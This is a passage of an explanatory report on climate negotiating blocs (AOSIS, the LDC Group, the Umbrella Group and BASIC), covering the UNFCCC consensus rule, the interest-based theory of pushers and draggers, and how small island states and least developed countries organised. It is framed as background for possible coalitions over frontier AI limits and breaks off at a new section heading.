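# Climate negotiating blocs, shared costs, and the coalitions that limits on AI might produce

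## What is a climate negotiating bloc, and what do the blocs bargain over?

A climate negotiating bloc is a group of states that coordinates its positions in the United Nations climate talks and often speaks there with one voice. Nearly every country belongs to at least one, and most developing countries belong to several. Four of the blocs represent very different interests: the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), the group of least developed countries (LDCs), the Umbrella Group of mostly rich countries outside the European Union, and BASIC (Brazil, South Africa, India and China). Their history may give some idea of what coalitions governments would form if they negotiated limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

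### The convention and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments adopted in 1992 and which entered into force in 1994. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. Its 198 parties meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, the convention's highest decision-making body. The first COP met in Berlin in 1995, and the thirty-first, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. Two later agreements, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, build on the convention, and their parties hold their own meetings alongside the COP.

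The COP takes almost all its decisions by consensus. The *Presiding Officers' Guide* (UNFCCC secretariat, 2025) describes consensus as general agreement without a vote, where no party formally objects. A country may dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on the record and still let the text pass. If it formally objects at the moment of adoption, the chair cannot go ahead, according to the guide. The chair can then ask the objector to settle for a recorded reservation, suspend the meeting for further consultations, or put the item off to a later session.

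This arrangement exists because governments never agreed on a voting rule. Depledge (2024), in *Guest post*, traced the dispute to the months before the Berlin COP, when the draft rules of procedure still contained the usual UN fallback of a two-thirds vote once all efforts at consensus had failed. Oil exporters, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, opposed voting on matters of substance, advised by lobbyists linked to fossil fuel interests. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus for decisions about money, where developing countries could otherwise outvote them. Ever since, the parties have applied the draft rules except rule 42, on voting, which the UNFCCC text of the rules prints in bold for that reason. A few matters can still go to a vote, including treaty amendments, which need a three-quarters majority, but governments avoid voting even on these.

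The number of objectors needed to stop a decision is less clear than the guide suggests. In Cancún in 2010, the COP president overruled Bolivia, which objected alone. Two years later in Doha, the president gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was asking to speak. Yet six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, and in 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States kept the COP from "welcoming" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. A handful of states can usually block a text, but their success depends on how the chair reads the rule and probably also on which states they are.

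At COP31, Turkey and Australia, which ran the conference jointly, proposed an overall political decision called the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The text contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, blames the EU. It also reports that the Arab Group, the African Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, had refused to support a roadmap away from fossil fuels. On both accounts, the consensus rule worked against everyone, because opponents could keep the fossil fuel language out and its supporters could then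 reject the remaining text. The parties also failed to agree on the agenda item about how the UNFCCC takes decisions, so that item passes automatically to the next COP.

### Two lists of countries

The convention divides its parties into two groups. Annex I lists the industrialised countries, including the formerly communist European states that were moving to market economies in 1992. All the others, from China to Tuvalu, are non-Annex I parties. The treaty expects Annex I countries to act first. In its decision approving the convention, the European Community described these countries' duty as a commitment to take measures to limit emissions.

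The lists rest on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". In the treaty's preamble, the parties noted that most past and current emissions had originated in developed countries (United Nations, 1992). According to Global Issues' *UN Framework Convention on Climate Change*, they also recognised that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low and that those countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. The think tank IEDM instead explains the principle in terms of capability, saying that every country has a role in reducing emissions but that the effort must take account of its economic and technological capabilities. In 1992, the countries that had caused most of the problem were roughly the same as those most able to deal with it. The two groups overlap less now that China is the largest emitter.

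The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997 and which took effect in 2005, gave the division legal force. According to the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, the convention had only encouraged industrialised countries to stabilise their emissions, whereas the protocol committed them to do so. Its targets bound 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, and the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol* gives the average reduction as five per cent against 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, whatever their size or rate of growth. A later amendment set a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, again only for Annex I countries. Under the Paris Agreement, every party instead submits a "nationally determined contribution", a plan whose level of ambition it chooses itself.

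### Who cuts, who pays and who is inspected

Most disputes between blocs are about emission cuts, money or inspection. Dialogue Earth's *Explained*, a guide to the blocs written for COP26 in 2021, describes the main groups' positions at the time.

The Umbrella Group holds that all countries, including developing ones, must cut emissions, and that responsibility should follow current emissions. BASIC replies that rich countries put more than 80% of the extra greenhouse gases into the atmosphere and must take the lead. A country's share of emissions depends heavily on the period counted. China emits the most today, but the United States accounts for about 25% of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1750 and the EU countries for 22%. AOSIS wants stronger cuts from everyone, which has sometimes put it on the EU's side and against BASIC, even though AOSIS and BASIC both consist of developing countries.

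The blocs bargain over money for cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer climate, and compensating for damage that adaptation cannot prevent. Developing countries largely agree that industrialised countries should provide this money, but they are much less willing to see the list of donors grow. In 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *Interactive*, they pushed back hard against what they saw as an attempt to widen the range of donor countries. At COP31, the parties left a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation undecided.

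The public feels less strongly about inspection, but the blocs have long argued over it. The Umbrella Group wants all countries to report and account for their emissions under equally strict rules. The Environmental Integrity Group, a small bloc that includes Switzerland, Mexico and South Korea, has gone further and demanded that international auditors verify developing countries' emissions cuts. Many developing countries have opposed this. A government that accepts outside auditors gives up some control over what others learn about its economy, even if its target is modest.

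### Groups that elect officers and groups that negotiate

The UN has five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and "Other States". In the climate talks, they mainly elect the Bureau, an eleven-member committee that advises the COP president. Two members come from each region and one from the small island states. The UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* explains that the regional groups do not usually present their members' substantive interests. Japan, for example, belongs to the Asia-Pacific group for elections but negotiates in the Umbrella Group with Australia, Canada and the United States, which are all "Other States". Africa is an exception, since its 54 countries also negotiate together.

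The UNFCCC membership list for 2025 has 16 active negotiating groups, and the secretariat's June 2026 contact list has the same 16. Four of them share no members with one another: the EU, the Umbrella Group, the Environmental Integrity Group, and the Group of 77 and China.

The Group of 77 and China, or G77, is the umbrella coalition of developing countries. They formed it in 1964 at the UN's first conference on trade and development, and it now operates throughout the UN system. The 2025 list includes 136 members, counting the Cook Islands, which take part in climate meetings by special permission. The chair rotates every year (Uruguay holds it in 2026) and often speaks for the whole group. But oil exporters, islands threatened by rising seas and fast-growing industrial powers want different treaties, so individual members and smaller blocs also speak for themselves. All four BASIC countries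 belong to the G77, as do 36 of the 39 AOSIS members and every LDC except Tuvalu.

Memberships also overlap a good deal below that level. Seven countries are both in AOSIS and on the 2025 list of LDCs. Sudan belongs to six groups: the G77, the African Group, the Arab States, the LDCs, the Like-Minded Developing Countries and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations. According to *Fragmentation in the climate change negotiations*, such overlaps have become more common because governments keep founding coalitions and seldom dissolve them. The chapter argues that shared members may help bring blocs together, but that a small delegation may struggle to attend every meeting and may find that two of its groups disagree. Something similar happened in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung report that some AOSIS and LDC members went with the EU to press the presidency for the fossil fuel roadmap, while other members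 of the same two blocs went to argue against it.

### Why states join

The most obvious reason countries form blocs is to share staff. COP negotiations run in many rooms at once, and a small ministry cannot send a specialist to each. A bloc can divide the topics among its members and employ people none of them could pay for alone. The UNFCCC (2026) list of chairs and coordinators includes advisers working for AOSIS and for the LDC chair, and a support unit for a group of eight Latin American countries.

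Weaker countries also band together to have some chance of being heard against the large powers, as Carbon Brief observes. The procedures of the talks give groups an advantage. Chairs consult groups as well as single countries before a session, and they check that all the major groups are in the room before a decision. Countries without a group can miss information. Belarus, Russia and Turkey belong to none, and Russia and Turkey have had to ask the secretariat for the messages it sends to groups.

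The third reason is protection. A country that refuses a demand alone invites pressure from all the others, and Bolivia's experience in Cancún suggests that a chair may overrule it. If four large countries refuse together, nobody can easily single one out. According to Dialogue Earth, the main force holding BASIC together is collective defence against demands for cuts from developed countries and some developing ones. A group can still be overruled, though, as Russia and its two supporters were in Doha.

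### The four blocs compared

The emitters in the table are those that were among the world's four largest in 2021, when China ranked first, followed by the United States, the EU and India.

| Bloc | Formed | Members | Largest emitters | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS | 1990 | 39 | None of the top four | The strongest possible cuts, with warming held to 1.5°C |
| LDC Group | The UNFCCC gives no founding year | 43 | None of the top four | Money and expertise for coping with climate harm, and compensation for losses |
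| Umbrella Group | After governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 | 11 | United States | Cuts by all countries, under the same reporting rules |
| BASIC | 2009 | 4 | China, India | Rich countries cut first and pay more, leaving others room to develop |

The number of LDCs falls as countries grow richer and leave the category. The 2025 list has 44 countries, and Laos left on 24 November 2026 (WTO, 2026), leaving 43. Bangladesh was due to leave on the same day, but the UN General Assembly gave it until 24 November 2029 and also granted Nepal three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Two of the remaining 43, Afghanistan and Myanmar, were not taking part in the talks when the secretariat drew up its list.

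The Umbrella Group has eleven members: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Norway, Ukraine, the United Kingdom (which joined in 2023) and the United States. The United States is at present a member mostly in name. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the UNFCCC in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, found no official American delegation in Antalya, though many governors and members of Congress had come independently.

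## How can costs and exposure predict which side a country takes?

Self-interest is the simplest explanation for the blocs' different demands. Countries that expect great harm from climate change ask for deep cuts in emissions, and countries that find cuts expensive resist them. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta turned this idea into a theory that uses those two variables to sort countries into four types. Other researchers have since applied the theory to the climate talks, with mixed results.

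### Two variables, four types

Exposure, which Sprinz and Vaahtoranta call "ecological vulnerability", is the harm a country expects if governments do nothing about the problem. Abatement cost is what the country gives up to reduce its emissions by a given amount. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta express this cost as a share of national income because the same amount of money is a greater burden for a poor country than for a rich one. They then classify each country as high or low on each variable.

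| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher suffers badly from the problem and can cut emissions cheaply, so it demands strict rules. A dragger suffers little and would find cuts expensive, so it resists them. A bystander also suffers little but could comply cheaply. An intermediate suffers badly but faces high costs, so it is a hesitant supporter. It follows that pushers demand the most, draggers the least, and the other two types fall in between. *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (Sprinz 1992) had already stated this ranking. The theory does not predict which of the middle two demands more.

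Countries can change type. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, stress that governments act on the harm they perceive, so new knowledge can shift a country's position even if the environment hasn't changed. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta likewise expected China to favour emission cuts far more if it came to see rising seas as a serious threat to its low-lying coasts. Costs also change, and usually fall as technology improves.

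### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers, all percentages of a country's GDP. If every country complies with a treaty, it prevents damage worth 3.0 in an exposed country and 0.5 in a sheltered one. Complying costs 0.3 where cutting emissions is cheap and 2.5 where it is expensive.

| Type | Avoided damage | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 3.0 | 0.3 | +2.7 |
| Intermediate | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
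| Bystander | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Dragger | 0.5 | 2.5 | -2.0 |

Three of the four types gain from the treaty, and only the dragger has reason to oppose it. The intermediate gains slightly more than the bystander, but this depends on the numbers. If the treaty spared exposed countries 2.6 instead of 3.0, the intermediate would gain only 0.1, less than the bystander.

### Wanting a treaty and paying under it

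The net gains above come from comparing a world in which every country cuts emissions with one in which none does. A government deciding whether to make its own cuts has to weigh their full cost against only its share of the benefit. Most of the benefit goes to other countries, because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere.

Suppose the intermediate's own cut yields a tenth of its avoided damage, or 0.3. The cut still costs it 2.5, so joining changes its net benefit by 0.3 - 2.5 = -2.2. If the others go ahead without it, it gets the remaining 2.7 of avoided damage at no cost, whereas it would net only 0.5 by taking part. It therefore has good reason to want a strict treaty and equally good reason to want other countries to carry it out. Enjoying the results of a common effort without contributing to it is called free-riding.

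Under the same assumption, the dragger gets -2.45 from its own cut, the bystander -0.25 and the pusher zero. A tenth is also far too high for a small island state, whose emissions are too small to affect its own climate noticeably. So a country's speeches in favour of deep cuts are weak evidence that it will cut its own emissions at its own expense.

Most environmental treaties deal with this by taking effect only once a minimum number of countries has joined. A country that stays out then risks stopping the treaty from taking effect and losing the benefits of other countries' efforts. *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard, 2011), a survey of the economic literature, reports that such rules can bring every country in when the model treats all countries as identical. When countries differ, those with enough bargaining power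 can still stay out and benefit.

In a later extension of the theory, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected exposed countries to comply better than sheltered ones, and even to follow a treaty's rules to some extent without signing it, especially where a country can protect itself by acting alone. That is plausible for acid rain, because part of a country's sulphur falls on its own lakes and forests. Free-riding makes it much less plausible for carbon dioxide. They also thought that a dragger might sign to extract resources from other countries or to influence later negotiations, and then do little or nothing. That expectation applies more easily to carbon dioxide.

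### Side payments and falling costs

In the example, other countries could persuade the dragger to accept an agreement by giving it something worth slightly more than 2.0% of its GDP. Political scientists call this a side payment, and it can be money, technology or another benefit.

Cheaper technology reduces the side payment needed. If the dragger's cost halves from 2.5 to 1.25, its net result improves from -2.0 to -0.75. The side payment shrinks by more than 60%, while the cost falls by only 50%, because the dragger's own small benefit covers a larger share of the lower cost. The intermediate's net result also improves, from +0.5 to +1.75. Research on clean technology can therefore change countries' negotiating positions without persuasion.

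Both mechanisms operated in the ozone talks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the Clinton White House, the parties later met in London and set up a fund to help developing countries meet their obligations. Costs also fell. West Germany announced that it would phase out CFCs by 1995 after its government concluded that substitutes were nearly ready for the market in almost all uses, according to a source cited in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. Countries with clean technology to sell had a further reason to favour strict rules, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found this motive in the acid rain talks too.

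A side payment also needs a donor that can afford it. The pusher in the example could pay 2.0% of its GDP and keep 0.7%, but only if the two economies are the same size. If the dragger's economy is ten times larger, the payment comes to 20% of the pusher's GDP. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that transfers work best when they are small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's. The ozone fund met this condition because rich countries were helping poorer ones, but the small islands in the climate talks do not meet it. DDRN's *Power and Participation in Climate Negotiations* credits AOSIS with influence over the agenda despite its limited economic weight, but that influence will not compensate an oil exporter for lost income. Any side payments large enough to matter have to come from big economies, including some reluctant to cut their own emissions.

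How the parties divide the money also seems to matter. Wangler and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which players with unequal payoffs could join a coalition to provide a common good. Membership and average contributions rose significantly when the coalition shared its earnings in proportion to what each player could have earned outside it.

### How well the predictions have held up

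Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested their theory on two treaties, the Montreal Protocol and a 1985 European agreement to reduce acid rain by cutting sulphur emissions at least 30%. *Public Participation in Climate Negotiations* (Hwang, 2025) lists their measures. For ozone, they measured exposure by skin cancer rates in the mid-1970s and cost by the intensity of CFC use. For acid rain, they measured exposure by how far acidity exceeded the level ecosystems could tolerate, and cost by the yearly expense of a 30% sulphur cut as a share of GDP.

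The predictions largely fitted the ozone talks, but they fitted two important countries less well. The grid classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end. The theory can explain West Germany's support, since the arrival of substitutes had lowered its costs. On acid rain, only the pushers behaved clearly as expected. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries in the other three groups were mostly passive, so the grid separated the pushers from the rest but did not distinguish the other three groups from one another.

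Climate change was a harder test for the theory. *Explaining national climate change policies* (Rowlands, 1995) applied it to 24 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Rowlands estimated each country's exposure from the effects of sea-level rise and of climate change on farming. He took costs from three earlier studies, and used figures on energy needs and alternative fuels for the countries those studies left out. He expected pushers to work for an agreement, draggers to resist it and intermediates to stay passive. His predictions were right for 11 of the 24 countries, only a little better than the eight or so expected from guessing at random among the three responses.

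Interviews from the same period give it more support. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss a 1997 study by Kawashima of carbon dioxide policy in five industrialised countries. Her interviewees from Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan expressed concern about the effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the high cost of cutting emissions, and the United States was the only laggard of the five. But interviewees also gave great weight to individual political leaders in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, who had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost.

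The broadest of these tests is an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster, 2018), which covered 116 countries. Schuster measured exposure with a vulnerability index from the University of Notre Dame, and cost by carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP. Schuster then determined each country's actual position by comparing its Paris pledge with an estimate of its fair share of the global effort, and divided the countries into quarters, from draggers at the bottom to pushers at the top.

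The grid put 37 countries (32%) in the right category, while guessing would have got about 29 right. Another 42 were one category off. Schuster adds the two groups together and concludes from the 68% total that the theory does rather well. That seems too generous, because random guesses among four ordered categories would be right or one category off about 63% of the time. Exposure alone correctly separated stronger from weaker pledges for 68% of the highly exposed countries and 61% of the others. Abatement cost alone was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

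The measure may explain part of the failure. Comparing a pledge with a fair share shows how much a country offers, whereas the theory is about the rules it wants for everyone. China and South Africa, both draggers according to the grid, were classed as pushers, probably because a calculation that counts emissions since 1850 assigns them a smaller share of the cuts. Pledges are a poor guide in other studies too. *Are National Climate Change Mitigation Pledges Shaped by Citizens' Climate Action Preferences?* (Welsch, 2024) found that countries with high emissions per person had promised larger percentage cuts, the opposite of what their costs would suggest.

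### Arbitrary lines and divided governments

The theory has no rule for where "low" ends and "high" begins. Schuster drew the line for cost at the median, but there is no reason why governments should begin to resist a treaty at exactly that point. With that cutoff, and with cost measured by emissions per dollar of GDP, Canada is high-cost and therefore a dragger, while the United States is low-cost and a bystander. This measure makes rich economies look cheap to clean up, even if they burn a lot of fuel per person. Using emissions per person instead would probably make the United States a dragger, which is how Sprinz and Vaahtoranta themselves saw its behaviour in the climate talks.

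The exact position of the dividing lines matters less when countries are far apart. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta make this a condition for using the grid, since the thresholds are less arbitrary and the sorting is more reliable when countries vary more on both axes. If cutting emissions cost 1.3% of GDP in one country and 1.4% in another, a line between them would put them in different types despite their similar costs. If costs were the same everywhere, only exposure would separate countries, leaving two types instead of four.

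Hwang had this problem with eight Caribbean island states, all members of AOSIS. They differed a good deal in how actively they took part in climate negotiations but hardly at all in their exposure, and comparable figures on abatement cost were not available, so Hwang could not use the grid to sort them. Hwang turned to domestic politics and found that the more active governments involved their citizens more in climate policy. A narrow range of countries may also have weakened Rowlands's results, since OECD members resemble one another more than they resemble Chad or the Maldives.

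A third weakness is the assumption that a state has a single interest and acts on it. Sprinz, drawing on the German political scientist Volker von Prittwitz, distinguishes three interests within a country. Polluters want to keep polluting, victims want protection, and makers of clean technology profit as long as the problem persists and governments want to fight it. A national average doesn't show which of these groups influences the minister. Ministers can also disagree with each other. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the 1985 sulphur agreement, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

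Legislatures also make it harder to predict which side a country will take. The grid puts the United States in a single box, but in Kyoto its negotiators and its Senate would have belonged in different ones. American negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, yet the United States never became a party. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang asked 26 participants and observers from Germany, Norway and the United States why the negotiators had not produced a treaty that the Senate could ratify. One explanation they examined is that the delegations in Kyoto had mistaken the Senate's advance warning for a bluff.

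Wangler and colleagues report a model in which citizens choose a government that cares less about the environment than they do, because it will bargain harder abroad. If real voters reason this way, a country's negotiating position will understate its people's concern, and the grid will rate the country as more exposed than its behavior suggests.

### Placing the four blocs

Even with these reservations, the grid yields predictions about the four blocs. The last column below shows the type that the theory assigns to the members covered in the thesis, based on Schuster's figures for exposure and cost. It does not show how those countries behaved.

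| Bloc | Exposure | Abatement cost | Expected role | Members' types in Schuster's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS | High | Low for most | Pusher | 7 pushers, 4 bystanders, 2 draggers |
| LDC Group | High | Few emissions to cut, but little money to cut them with | Pusher or intermediate | All pushers or intermediates |
| Umbrella Group | Low | High, unless measured against GDP | Dragger or bystander | 8 bystanders, 3 draggers |
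| BASIC | Mixed | High, except in Brazil | No single role | 2 draggers, 1 intermediate, 1 bystander |

AOSIS is the clearest case. Its members should demand the strictest treaty, and most have little fossil fuel industry to protect. For this reason, *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* lists various small Pacific nations and most Caribbean islands among the states that credibly want action. Trinidad and Tobago, an oil and gas producer, is an exception. Some of the other anomalies come from the vulnerability index, which counts a country's ability to adapt as well as the physical danger. Barbados, Dominica and Grenada therefore appear as sheltered, although few diplomats would describe them that way.

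The least developed countries should also want deep cuts, but with more conditions attached. A country with hardly any power stations has few emissions to reduce, yet building a clean energy system may cost it a large share of its income. To the extent that its costs are high, it is an intermediate and has an incentive to free-ride, so it should press for strict obligations on others and for money to cover its own.

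All eleven members of the Umbrella Group count as sheltered in Schuster's data, so the grid predicts that they will make modest demands, or resist outright if their costs are high. The number of draggers among them depends almost entirely on how one measures cost.

BASIC is the bloc that fits this scheme least well, because its four members fall into three of the four categories: China and South Africa are draggers, India is an intermediate and Brazil is a bystander. None is a pusher, which might be enough to unite them against demands for early cuts. But if cost and exposure alone decided who negotiates with whom, India would have at least as much reason to negotiate alongside Senegal or Mozambique as alongside China.

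## Why did small islands and the least developed countries organise their own groups?

The islands founded AOSIS in 1990, before the climate convention existed. The LDCs formed their own group in 2001, when governments were settling the detailed rules of the Kyoto Protocol. The G77 already spoke for most members of both groups, but its positions also had to suit oil exporters and large industrial powers.

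### Malé and Geneva

In November 1989, the Maldives hosted a conference on sea-level rise in its capital, Malé. Fourteen island states attended, according to *When small island nations speak, we should listen* (Tagai, 2019). The United Nations circulated the delegates' closing statement as the *Male' Declaration on Global Warming and Sea Level Rise* (1989). The delegates cited a broad scientific consensus that the world could warm by 1 to 2°C by 2030, and warned that rising seas might threaten the survival of some island states. They argued that industrialised countries had a moral obligation to begin cutting emissions because those countries had released most of the greenhouse gases over two centuries. They also wanted industrialised countries to provide money and technology, with priority for the states in most immediate danger, and wanted talks on a climate convention to start as soon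 as possible.

The conference set up an Action Group to coordinate the small states' approach, with members from the Caribbean, the South Pacific, the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean. A year later, 24 island states founded AOSIS under the leadership of the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, 2012). The United Nations' *Bureau of the AOSIS* places the founding at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva.

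The first chair, Robert Van Lierop, was an American civil rights lawyer whom Vanuatu had recruited as its UN ambassador. He remembers a less formal beginning, and told Gabbatiss (2023) in *The Carbon Brief Interview* that the islands "just gradually came together" over an issue that was urgent for all of them. He added that other countries had seldom listened to them at the UN.

### A second group a decade later

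Article 4.9 of the convention required the parties to take full account of the LDCs' needs when they decided on funding and technology, but this had little effect. The LDCs still had no dedicated group in 1999, when Youssef Nassef joined the UNFCCC secretariat, where he now directs work on adaptation. In *The Evolution of LDCs in the UN Climate Process*, Nassef (2026) writes that the floods that devastated Mozambique in 2000 strengthened the case for a group.

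At COP6 in The Hague later that year, LDC negotiators concluded that their countries needed separate attention, although they shared many priorities with the rest of the G77. They obtained their own section in a draft decision, which the parties adopted at COP7 in Marrakesh in 2001. The decision created a fund for the LDCs, an expert group to advise them, and a programme under which each country would list its most urgent measures for coping with climate harm. Spotlight Nepal's *Climate Change* (2015) says the LDC Group was formed at COP7. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research organisation, helped senior LDC negotiators create the group, according to its *Providing on-demand legal, technical and strategic advice*.

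The two groups also differ in how their membership is decided. The islands chose one another because they feared the same thing, but the UN decides which countries are "least developed", using income and other measures. The LDC Group therefore includes mountainous Nepal as well as low-lying Bangladesh.

### Small emissions and cuts by others

AOSIS members together account for less than 1% of the world's land, population, output and greenhouse gas emissions, according to Betzold and colleagues. Yet the Maldives, Kiribati and Tuvalu consist entirely of low atolls, and their people could lose all their national territory. Most of the Maldives lies less than a metre above sea level. Belize and Cuba also face serious damage along their coasts but may be able to adapt.

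The LDCs have far more people, about 14% of the world's population. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, put their share of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 at less than 4%. It also found that 69% of deaths from climate-related disasters over the previous fifty years were in these countries. Many of these disasters would have happened without global warming, so the figure reflects the danger of bad weather in poor countries more than the harm emissions have done so far.

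Under Kyoto, neither group had to pay for the cuts it demanded, because no AOSIS member or LDC was on the Annex I list. Most islands count as pushers partly because they can cut emissions cheaply, but this hardly mattered during the Kyoto talks, since a country with no target has no compliance costs, however expensive its power stations would be to replace.

Emissions cuts would have had a small cost for the small islands' group, since some members earned money from fossil fuels. Singapore has a large port and a strong interest in the rules for ship fuel, and Trinidad and Tobago sells oil and gas. Deep cuts abroad would eventually shrink their markets. Even so, Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador submitted the islands' proposal for a binding treaty in 1994. Perhaps the loss of customers seemed remote, while the proposal required nothing of her country at home.

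### Putting a text on the table

A small delegation cannot threaten sanctions or offer much money, but it can write a draft before larger countries have agreed on theirs. AOSIS did this from the beginning. In June 1991, while governments were still negotiating the convention, Vanuatu proposed a climate fund on behalf of AOSIS, to be financed by rich countries. In December, it also proposed an International Insurance Pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from rising seas.

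*Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law* (Toussaint, 2023) explains how the pool would have worked. Industrialised countries would have paid into it, an idea taken from existing schemes for nuclear accidents and oil spills. It would have paid nothing for the first ten years, and after that only if both the sea level and its rate of rise passed agreed thresholds. A country could have claimed for land it abandoned or buildings it had to raise, while the separate climate fund would have covered sea walls. Assessors would have valued the property before any claim arose.

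Industrialised countries strongly opposed the pool, and negotiators dropped it from the final text of 1992. Thirty years later, at COP27 in Egypt, governments agreed to create a fund for "loss and damage", the diplomatic term for climate harm that adaptation does not prevent. Historians of the subject usually trace the idea to the AOSIS proposal. The COP president read out a condition that the talks on funding would not involve liability or compensation, so governments had still not accepted the principle behind the islands' original claim.

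AOSIS's most ambitious text was its draft protocol of September 1994. Under the convention, the secretariat must send any proposed protocol to governments at least six months before the COP that considers it. The first COP was to open on 28 March 1995, and the secretariat sent out the draft on 21 September, a week before the deadline. The main terms, as they appear in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994), were these:

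- Annex I countries would cut carbon dioxide by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2005 and negotiate targets for other gases.
- They would review the targets within five years, in the light of the latest science.
- Developing countries would have no new targets, though they could volunteer for them.
- Annex I countries would ensure that developing countries received the best available clean technology on favourable terms.
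- The protocol would take effect once thirty countries had ratified it.

The 20% figure came from the "Toronto target", which campaigners and scientists had discussed since a 1988 conference there. Governments debated the draft in February 1995. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a daily record of UN environmental talks, reported that oil exporters and China thought negotiations premature, and that only some developing countries backed the draft at first. Most rich countries supported some kind of protocol, although the American delegates generally avoided the word. Germany offered a rival proposal with a weaker target, returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and suggested limits for the more advanced developing countries. The G77 repeatedly rejected those limits, which probably made the AOSIS draft more attractive to G77 members.

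By the time the COP opened in Berlin, many journalists and campaigners thought it would fail unless governments agreed to negotiate a protocol. The delegates agreed, and the result was the Kyoto Protocol, with an average cut of only five per cent. The islands had thus helped to decide what governments negotiated about. The protocol kept their exemption for developing countries but did not include the larger cut they wanted.

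### Science, morality and borrowed lawyers

The islands combined a moral argument with a scientific one. According to *Climate Change Convention COP-1 Highlights* (1995), a speaker for the draft protocol at the Berlin COP argued that the islands were being hit first and hardest by a problem they had not caused. He added that scientists thought cuts of 60 to 80% were necessary to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The 20% cut requested in the draft was modest by comparison. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Van Lierop had earlier told those who wanted more certainty before acting.

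Both arguments needed evidence, and the islands obtained it early by securing a part in the work that led to the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. Their proposals concentrated on sea-level rise because it was easier to measure than other effects and easy to picture. But moral arguments work only on governments that already accept some responsibility, or whose voters do, and the oil exporters who opposed the draft protocol showed no sign of either.

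Many of the islands' lawyers came from elsewhere. The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a public interest organisation, advised the islands for free, and Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer working with it, largely drafted the insurance pool. In September 1991, the John Merck Fund, an American philanthropy, recorded a grant to the *Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development* (1991) for legal advice to small islands during the convention talks. Tuvalu later took on Ian Fry, an Australian and former Greenpeace activist, as its chief negotiator. The LDCs relied on outsiders too. From 2011 to 2015, IIED (2018) gave their group technical, logistical and financial support and helped promote its positions in the media.

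This help made up for very small delegations. AOSIS countries sent 67 people to Berlin, about two each. The help also makes it harder to know whose ideas a group is presenting, although the islands' basic demands predate the lawyers. The Malé delegates had already called for emissions cuts, money and technology in 1989.

Finally, both groups sought recognition in the rules themselves. The convention mentions small islands in Article 4.8 and the LDCs in Article 4.9. Small islands also gained a seat on the COP's Bureau, where only the UN's five regional groups had previously had seats, and later on the boards of several climate funds. Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian (1999), in *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, called the convention a "singular triumph" for the islands. They had negotiated for AOSIS, which gave them reason to view it favourably. But Article 4.8 is a long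 list that also includes countries whose economies depend on selling fossil fuels. The seats have probably been worth more, since they give the islands a say in how the funds operate.

### How 1.5°C reached the Paris Agreement

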